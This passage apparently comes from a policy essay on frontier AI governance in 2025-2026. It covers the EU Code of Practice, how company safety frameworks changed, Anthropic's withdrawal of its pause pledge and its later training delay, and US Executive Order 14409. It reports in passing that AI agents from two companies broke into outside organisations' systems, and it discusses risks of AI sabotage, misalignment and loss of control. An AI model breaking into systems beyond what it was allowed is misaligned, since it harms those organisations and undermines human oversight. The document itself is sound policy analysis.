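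### What the Code took from the companies

Anthropic said that the Code's mandatory frameworks "build upon" its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The company has an obvious interest in claiming credit, but Papadatos, who gave feedback on drafts of the Code, also likens the Code's frameworks to existing company policies, and its model reports to the model cards that companies already publish. The table compares the main parts.

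| Part of the Code | Earlier company practice | What the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security framework | Frameworks such as Anthropic's | Unredacted access for the AI Office and a review at least once a year |
| Risk tiers | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Measurable tiers, forecasts and a safety margin |
| Risk assessment | Tests of what a model can do | Estimates of how likely and how severe the harm would be |
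| Outside evaluation | Voluntary and uneven | Independent evaluators, unless the developer can justify doing without them |
| Model report | Model cards and system cards | A justification for releasing the model, sent to the AI Office |

Papadatos found that no company's framework fully covered all four of the Code's risks. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, for example, and Meta's left out loss of control. The drafters therefore adopted the form of the companies' frameworks but asked for considerably more content.

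The Code also ties its standards to industry practice. It defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of these models accept as the best for assessing and reducing risk. The required standard is often the "state of the art", which goes beyond best practice, but developers still help set the starting point. If they all adopted weaker methods, the AI Office would find it harder to argue that the old ones were still best practice.

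The borrowing is better evidence of the template's strength than the Act's survival is. The drafters finished their work almost six months after the revocation, and they could have proposed something different, such as a fixed list of tests that every model must pass. They kept the companies' approach without any encouragement from Washington. They may have done so because another approach would have been burdensome, or because they thought frameworks suited a field in which nobody yet knew which tests to require.

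Influence soon ran in the other direction as well. In 2024, METR surveyed company policies to find what they had in common. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the European Code and secondarily on that survey. A company starting from this sample would be following a European text that itself built on American companies' policies. This is path dependence, since each document made the next one easier to write, but the drafters still added new demands.

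### Which American companies signed

The Code is voluntary, but companies that break the Act itself risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the Code can show they comply with the Act by following it, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, from the think tank interface, contrasts this with the Seoul commitments, which were not backed by such a law, and predicts that most developers will use the Code to show compliance.

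The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed none of it.

The companies gave different reasons. Anthropic praised the Code's transparency and said flexible standards could support innovation, while OpenAI, according to Papadatos, valued it as a way to demonstrate compliance. Google signed but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI acknowledged that part of the Code "promotes AI safety" but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and objected to its copyright rules. PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance* reports that Meta refused to sign because of legal uncertainties.

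These signatures are weak evidence that the companies liked the Code. They would have had to obey the Act anyway, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that disliked the Code could still have signed it as the easiest way to stay in the European market.

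xAI's choice is more revealing. It could have refused everything, as Meta did, but it accepted the chapter that most resembles the template and rejected the two on transparency and copyright. This suggests that the frontier safety rules were relatively easy for an otherwise hostile company to accept.

Meta's case shows that having its own framework did not commit a company to the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares the Code's measures with company policies, dates the latest version of Meta's framework to 14 July 2025, four days after the Code came out. Meta kept its framework instead of adopting the Code and accepted the risk that the regulator would find it inadequate. It must still meet the Act's duties, because the Code is only one way of complying with them.

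### American pressure and the simplification package

The companies signed while their own government was campaigning against European regulation. On 11 February 2025, three weeks after the revocation, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He added that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies.

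In July's Action Plan, the White House complained that too many international efforts on AI governance had promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct. That passage was aimed at bodies such as the United Nations and the G7, but it appeared less than two weeks after the European Code. By 1 August, according to Bertuzzi, the administration was accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. Papadatos mentions a letter in which 46 technology chief executives asked for a two-year pause in the duties for general-purpose models. The duties still began on schedule on 2 August.

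The EU did later soften other parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a simplification package called the Digital Omnibus, and Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring and in some safety equipment, will start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Parliament's stated reason was that the necessary technical standards and support had to be ready first.

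The package left the frontier rules unchanged. Lawfare noted during the negotiations that the delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, and DLA Piper later confirmed that the rules for those models remained in place. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported on 29 July that the changes were in force and had expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. The office can now inspect companies on site and has sole responsibility for many products built on a developer's own model. If American pressure contributed to the package, it did not weaken the rules that most resemble Biden's order.

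The EU also kept its 10^25 threshold, although the experts who drafted the safety chapter had asked the Commission to reconsider it. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, shows the same figure and allows the Commission to change it through secondary legislation known as a delegated act, without rewriting the AI Act.

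The American threshold, by contrast, may cover too few models. If sharing a number were valuable enough to keep the template in place, American and European legislators should have moved toward each other's figure. Neither side has, and the EU's failure to update a number it can easily change looks more like inertia than lock-in.

### Enforcement and access to Mythos

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents from developers, obtain access to their models for evaluation and order corrections (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It was in another dispute with Washington at the time. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Trump had threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different digital law. She also reports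 that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 on its AI safety team.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The Commission was investigating both companies because their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems that summer, including Hugging Face's in OpenAI's case. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

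European officials were now pressing American companies for more than they had offered, which answers a doubt about the signatures. The outcome is less certain. Lawyers told reporters that the Act exempts research and so may not cover incidents during testing, and California's law has a similar gap.

The Commission first sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model through negotiation. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to the IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would, if needed, use the powers it would gain in August to obtain Mythos.

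Anthropic and the Commission met in San Francisco on 29 May. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would join Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations test Anthropic's Mythos model before its wider release. The Commission confirmed only "productive meetings" about possible access, according to Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* (2026), although some accounts treated the access as settled. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source who said the two sides still had to agree on terms for secure access. An ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not yet have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

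The offer resembled CAISI's voluntary testing agreements, but the resemblance is poor evidence that the EU was copying Washington, because European officials wanted access out of fear of attacks on European systems. The Commission's upcoming powers may have given Anthropic a reason to cooperate, though the company had also invited other organisations to use Mythos for defence.

Later that month, Washington showed that it could still interfere by temporarily barring users outside the United States from Anthropic's newer Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published on 15 June, treated the restriction as a further step toward making such cut-offs normal and called for greater European autonomy. The EU had not needed American support to write its rules, but it could not guarantee access to the models they covered. If Washington imposed similar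 controls again, an American developer might have to break American law to give the AI Office the access it demanded.

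## What developers kept and what they dropped

American developers wrote their safety frameworks without a federal order, and they could rewrite them at will until European and Californian law took effect. Their actions after January 2025 are therefore good evidence of how much the template needed government support. Companies were much quicker to abandon the promise to stop training or hold back a model until safeguards were ready than to stop publishing a document, listing the worst risks and testing for them. Keeping that promise can lose a company its lead over rivals, while the other practices mostly take staff time.

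### Five frameworks since January 2025

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks in force when Trump revoked Biden's order. Meta and xAI published their first ones in February 2025, around the deadline they had accepted at Seoul, so the revocation did not stop the practice from spreading. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It found that all five of these developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

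Some of the additions were substantial. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and its own internal use of models. Meta added provisions on loss of control, which Papadatos had found missing in 2025, and more detail on how it identifies threats.

Over the same period, according to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or voided their pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors do.

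| Developer | January 2025 | Additions by mid-2026 | A weakness the index identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Framework with a promise to pause | Risk reports and public safety goals | Withdrew the promise to pause |
| OpenAI | Framework | Fuller framework | Company leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | Framework | Manipulation, misalignment and internal use | Unclear who besides executives can stop a release |
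| Meta | None published | First framework, then more on threats and loss of control | No mechanism for auditing compliance |
| xAI | None published | First framework, then a fuller one | Crossing a threshold has no set effect on release |

xAI is not on the institute's list of companies that retreated, perhaps because it had promised so little. Its framework contains thresholds, but no procedure connects them to a decision about releasing a model.

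By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. The pledge now depended on nearly everyone agreeing, whereas a single company could have kept the earlier version alone. The institute notes that the proposals do not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

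### Anthropic's promise and its escape clause

Many other developers modeled their policies on Anthropic's, and the company has documented its changes in unusual detail. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the version in force when the order was revoked, committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

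The policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model could help people with modest expertise make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, against both misuse and theft of the model's weights. If it could not do so in time, it would have to pause. Anthropic left levels 4 and above largely undefined. It expected some of the measures to be more than any single company could carry out, and hoped that governments would by then see the danger and help coordinate.

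The promise had an exception from the start. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version was much broader. If a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and would then invest heavily in persuading the US government to act. So by January 2025 the promise already depended on competitors, though Anthropic put the condition in a footnote.

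The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists smaller changes the company made during 2025. In March the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. In May it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level 3 security had to stop, arguing that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. It also put level 3 into effect for the first time that month.

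Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out had become difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a much higher one and turned the affirmative case into a recommendation for the whole industry. It did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so the public lost less information than the timing might suggest.

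### Why Anthropic gave it up

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. One of the three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the rewrite was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

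Another reason was the "anti-regulatory political climate". Anthropic wrote that policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety discussions had not yet gained traction at the federal level. Finally, it doubted that one company could meet the higher levels' requirements. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND calls its most demanding standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible" and says that meeting it will likely require help from the national security community.

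The political argument is the closest thing to direct evidence that the federal retreat changed what a developer was willing to promise. Anthropic had been counting on stronger rules than those in Biden's order. No president had yet proposed such rules, but revoking the order made them less likely. The order would not have made any rival pause or helped protect weights against foreign intelligence services, so those two problems would have existed even if it had stayed in place.

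The policy itself puts more weight on competition. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic withdrew the promise because of a conflict it expected, before the promise had been tested.

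### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list includes keeping safeguards at least as strong as level 3. The old policy would eventually have required security against theft by capable states, but that is now only on the second list.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It does not treat these goals as binding, but it grades its progress publicly and says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it has failed to reach it. One goal was to find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system for this and met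 the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which goes beyond a system card by assessing the overall level of risk and explaining why the company went ahead. The reports cover public models and some that only Anthropic's staff use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than 60 pages to the danger from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, including how the company monitors internal use and where its argument might be wrong. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must both approve the report if the company justifies a decision largely by pointing out that other developers' models pose similar risks.

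Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version could not judge its conclusions. Since April 2026 the trust can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewers.

The nearest replacement for the old promise is an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Would it delay? |
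|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no rival soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed the rivals' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
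| Strong evidence shows that a rival has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

No row covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation Anthropic thinks likely and gave as its reason for the rewrite. In that case, Anthropic has promised to be open about the risk but has not promised to stop.

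### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding, then dropped it when it became inconvenient. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the wider retreat a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks in general. The institute urged Anthropic to restore its commitment. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged that its biggest change was the move away from implied commitments to pause.

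Anthropic argued that it would have been less honest to keep the old structure and define the higher levels so that they were easy to meet. It thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. In April, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added a statement that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. This addresses the fear that the new policy might forbid caution, but it does not address the complaint, because a company is already free to pause without a policy.

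Williams and Freund at first viewed the new version rather negatively, mainly because they thought dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought a public pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and doubted that a report admitting to high risk would have the same effect. They changed their minds as they studied the new version, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause and preferred candour to a promise the company would not keep. They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic had.

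Their strongest argument for the change is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The awkward decision about Opus 4.6 fits that pattern, as do the events of the autumn.

### The threshold and the November delay

Anthropic now counts a model as highly capable if it crosses a threshold for automating AI research. A model can cross it if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example, developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a baseline year, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, they would make two years of such gains in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

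Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 and the latest as of that summer, it specified that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but the overall pace of progress stays flat or slows because of other factors. This makes the threshold harder to reach, but the reason is coherent, since Anthropic wants to detect runaway acceleration and a steady pace would not indicate it.

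The cut-off date for the August Risk Report came a week later. METR reviewed the report's chapter on automated research, with extensive access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. An outside body had used internal evidence to publicly question the company's judgement about its own threshold, which went beyond what the old policy had required.

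Five days after that review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment to the company's share prospectus that based this claim on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. In an assessment dated the day before, the company had concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 itself probably did not meet the threshold. Under the old policy, declaring that the threshold had been met could have forced a pause. Anthropic did so only after removing that consequence, as the argument about incentives would predict, although a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose what it knows.

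On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he said the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had. He added that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

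As a third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called this experimental.

Holding back training until security improves is close to what the 2024 policy had promised. But Anthropic chose the standard, timing and length of this delay itself, and could have chosen otherwise without breaking any published commitment. The financial cost is unclear. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, less than two weeks after they began trading. Nolan also notes that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, so Anthropic also had a reputation to repair.

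One of those critics, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, acknowledges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company. But he adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that at other times it doesn't, and that outsiders cannot always see when events have forced it to act.

### Separate documents for the law

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Anthropic met that duty with a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (19 December 2025) explains that the new framework will serve for SB 53 and other regulation, while the Responsible Scaling Policy will remain voluntary and describe what the company considers best practice.

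Anthropic's compliance framework and its voluntary policy no longer cover the same risks. The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. Williams and Freund noticed that when Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy two months later, it removed radiological and nuclear risks along with references to cyber operations, which the policy had only ever treated as a capability under assessment, not a formal category. They suggest that Anthropic may no longer have thought these risks likely to cause a catastrophe on the scale the policy addresses. The company still describes how it handles them in the compliance framework, which it wrote for the law.

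Anthropic also uses two definitions of catastrophe. The one in SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for deaths and damage, while the one in its voluntary policy covers existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. A company could reasonably want a separate document for each, and Anthropic has argued that including every legal duty in its policy would make the policy less focused.

SB 53 penalises developers that break their own frameworks, which has the less welcome effect of giving them a reason to keep their most ambitious promises out of those frameworks. Anthropic's promise to pause was in its separate voluntary policy, which it could rewrite without having to justify the change to the state, although it explained the change openly and at length. In its December announcement, the company praised SB 53 for ensuring that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models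 improve or competition intensifies, but it was referring to transparency practices, which the law does protect.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, based its disputed accusation against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex on SB 53. A year earlier, the group could only have accused OpenAI of breaking its word.

### How good the frameworks are

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade the nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. It grouped 37 indicators into six subjects. The experts gave each company a letter grade in the subjects they knew best and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades. The four indicators for safety frameworks came from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates such frameworks. They cover how a company identifies risks, whether it sets measurable thresholds for them, how it treats those risks, and who is responsible.

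Anthropic received a B- for its framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Google DeepMind also got a C overall, while the other four got lower grades overall than for their frameworks. Anthropic had the highest overall grade of the five, a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3), and xAI's fell from a D the previous winter to an F. None of the five got above a D+ for its plans to manage extreme risks from future systems.

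xAI published a framework but was graded only one step above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese companies that had published none and each received a D-. The institute attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation. Mistral, Europe's leading developer, got an F, and the institute urged it to publish a full framework. European law had not produced good public documents even in Europe, though the EU's Code of Practice asks companies to publish only summaries, and the Commission could not yet enforce the law's duties at the evidence cutoff.

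These grades depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose, and the institute cannot check whether companies do what they describe. The institute also has its own views, and companies score higher on one of its information-sharing indicators if they endorse a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The framework grades are less open to the objection that they reflect the institute's views, and readers can see the specific faults the reviewers found, such as thresholds that nobody can measure, in the documents themselves.

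### What held without Washington

The period closest to one without government pressure on developers was the six months or so between the revocation and the start of the European and Californian duties. During those months, Meta and xAI published frameworks, and Anthropic put its level 3 safeguards into use. Developers therefore kept the published document, the capability tests and the list of named risks without federal backing, though they could see European enforcement coming.

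Competition for staff may have helped. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice after a few candidates did this. He is not a neutral source, but this mechanism would spread frameworks among rivals whatever a government did. It resembles Arthur's point that a choice becomes more attractive as others make it.

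Legal duties better explain the parts that companies had less reason to maintain on their own. The clearest example is Anthropic's compliance framework, which still covers nuclear, radiological and cyber risks. The fuller documents that companies issued as deadlines approached may be another, although some companies might have improved their frameworks anyway.

The voluntary promise to pause unilaterally did not last. The closest remaining equivalent is in the EU's Code, which allows signatories to proceed with a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable.

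Convenience explains this pattern much better than lock-in does, because companies kept what was cheap or already in place and gave up the promise that might have delayed a release. Anthropic's level 3 safeguards are the best case for some path dependence, since the company had already paid to develop them and kept them through the rewrite. But it described their cost as reasonable and believed they worked, so it had good reasons to keep them regardless of what it had already spent.

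A railway gauge persists because each railway gains by using the same gauge as the others. A promise to pause also lacks this property, because when every other developer has promised to stop, the one that continues gains the most. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would erase nearly half of a three-month lead. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, but he now wants Congress to regulate the pace of frontier development for every company, so that a developer that slows down does not lose its lead to a rival.

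## Whether the federal measures of 2026 restored the template

At the start of 2026, the federal government tested some models by agreement, but it had no compute threshold or reporting requirement and did not delay releases. By December, officials had forced two of Anthropic's models offline, persuaded OpenAI to delay the full launch of one of its models, and got six companies to promise to hire outside auditors. These measures let the government see powerful models earlier but restored little else from the template. In some ways, they gave officials more influence over a release than Biden's order had.

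### Mythos and the order of 2 June

Anthropic announced Mythos in April and at first gave it only to the companies and agencies in Project Glasswing, so they could fix flaws in their own systems. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in AI policy to that announcement. He writes that for months beforehand, Trump's officials had dismissed worries about national security and dealt with AI mainly by trying to override state safety laws.

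By May, officials had drafted an executive order that would have given the government up to 90 days with a powerful model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, and several companies had planned to send executives to the signing. He cancelled it because he disliked the text, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", as Fortune (2026) reported. His former adviser David Sacks had turned against the draft, which surprised White House staff who thought he supported it, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

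Trump signed a revised version without ceremony on 2 June. BGR found two notable changes: the 90-day period was cut to 30 days, and the commerce secretary was added to the list of officials to be consulted.

The result was Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it is about defending computer systems. Trump gave agencies 30 days to better protect military and civilian networks and to set up a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. He also wanted rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to have better defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

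Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring a model's cyber capabilities. They also had to set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides whether a model qualifies.

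The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A participating developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer can help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, and can give officials access for up to 30 days before those partners get it. A company that gives its partners a month with the model before a public launch could therefore give the government access two months before that launch.

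Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer applies only to that section. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and Commerce used one of those powers ten days later.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers might decline to take part in the plan, that the threshold might be too narrow, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. Trump also provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse.

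### How the two orders differ

Trump's order differs from Biden's in every part that matters to the template, and Trump did not present it as a return to Biden's order. In its opening paragraph, he takes credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that the previous administration had placed on developers.

| Part | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
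| Threshold | 10^26 operations, as a stopgap | A classified level of cyber capability |
| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Lead agencies | Commerce, with NIST writing guidance on tests | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with Commerce consulted |
| What developers provide | Reports on training, security and their own test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
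| Publicity | Public thresholds, confidential company reports | Classified benchmark, unpublished framework |
| Legal force | Compulsory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |

PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* nevertheless calls the underlying logic "structurally identical", because both presidents wanted the government to see powerful models before the public did. That describes the purpose fairly, but the headline is misleading because Biden's order required reports from companies and did not set up a government review that Trump could abolish. The closest precedent for the 30-day access is the two testing agreements that AISI signed in 2024, which Trump's officials had kept.

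The new threshold corrects a weakness in the old one by measuring what a model can do instead of how much computing went into it. But it covers only cyberattacks, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens and mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a wider shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security.

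Some concern about human control remained. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum on the government's own use of AI for national security. It requires the systems agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". According to the Congressional Research Service, he also told defence and intelligence officials to work with companies on securing data centres and advanced AI.

Keeping the threshold secret weakens lock-in. California and New York could copy the 10^26 figure because it was public, but no state or foreign government can adopt a threshold that the NSA keeps classified. Nor can a developer build one set of procedures around it for use in several places. If federal officials had returned to regulating frontier AI because they valued a common standard, they would have had good reason to choose a threshold that others could share.

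The secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to check the work. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standard independently. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order contains none.

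### Export controls and the secret framework

On 12 June the Commerce Department barred everyone except US nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic's newest models. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and foreign partners working on cyber defence, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic suspended both models for all users the next day.

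The government soon began to retreat. On 26 June Anthropic said it could release Mythos 5 to a group of large American companies and agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5, which Anthropic says has stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, was available to the public worldwide by 1 July.

Officials also influenced OpenAI's plans without using export controls. On 26 June the company launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but changed course at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes him and cites an 8 July report that the administration had approved a broad release.

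A White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was ready by 3 August but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration had still not released it by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

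Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, which makes the fullest case that the government now licenses frontier models in practice. He accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that officials now decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He also argues that other developers saw what happened to Anthropic and so have good reason to treat a request as an order.

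The export controls do not legally contradict the June order, though Conner calls them a "stark contradiction" of it. The order disclaimed licensing only under section 3, and Commerce relied on a separate power. This distinction is little help to a developer, which faces the same delay whichever power officials use.

The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. His main complaint is that officials have no public rules to follow. He imagines a president giving his own party's committee early access to a powerful model before an election while denying it to the other party, or delaying a release to help a rival company in which his family had invested.

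The argument about discretion is stronger than the claim that a licensing system exists. The evidence comes from two companies over less than four weeks. Under a licensing law, a company knows that it needs permission and can usually appeal a refusal. OpenAI instead agreed to a request, and nobody outside the government knows what officials would have done if it had refused. Chatham House's description, "ad hoc government control", fits the policy better than "licensing" does, because officials reversed it within three weeks.

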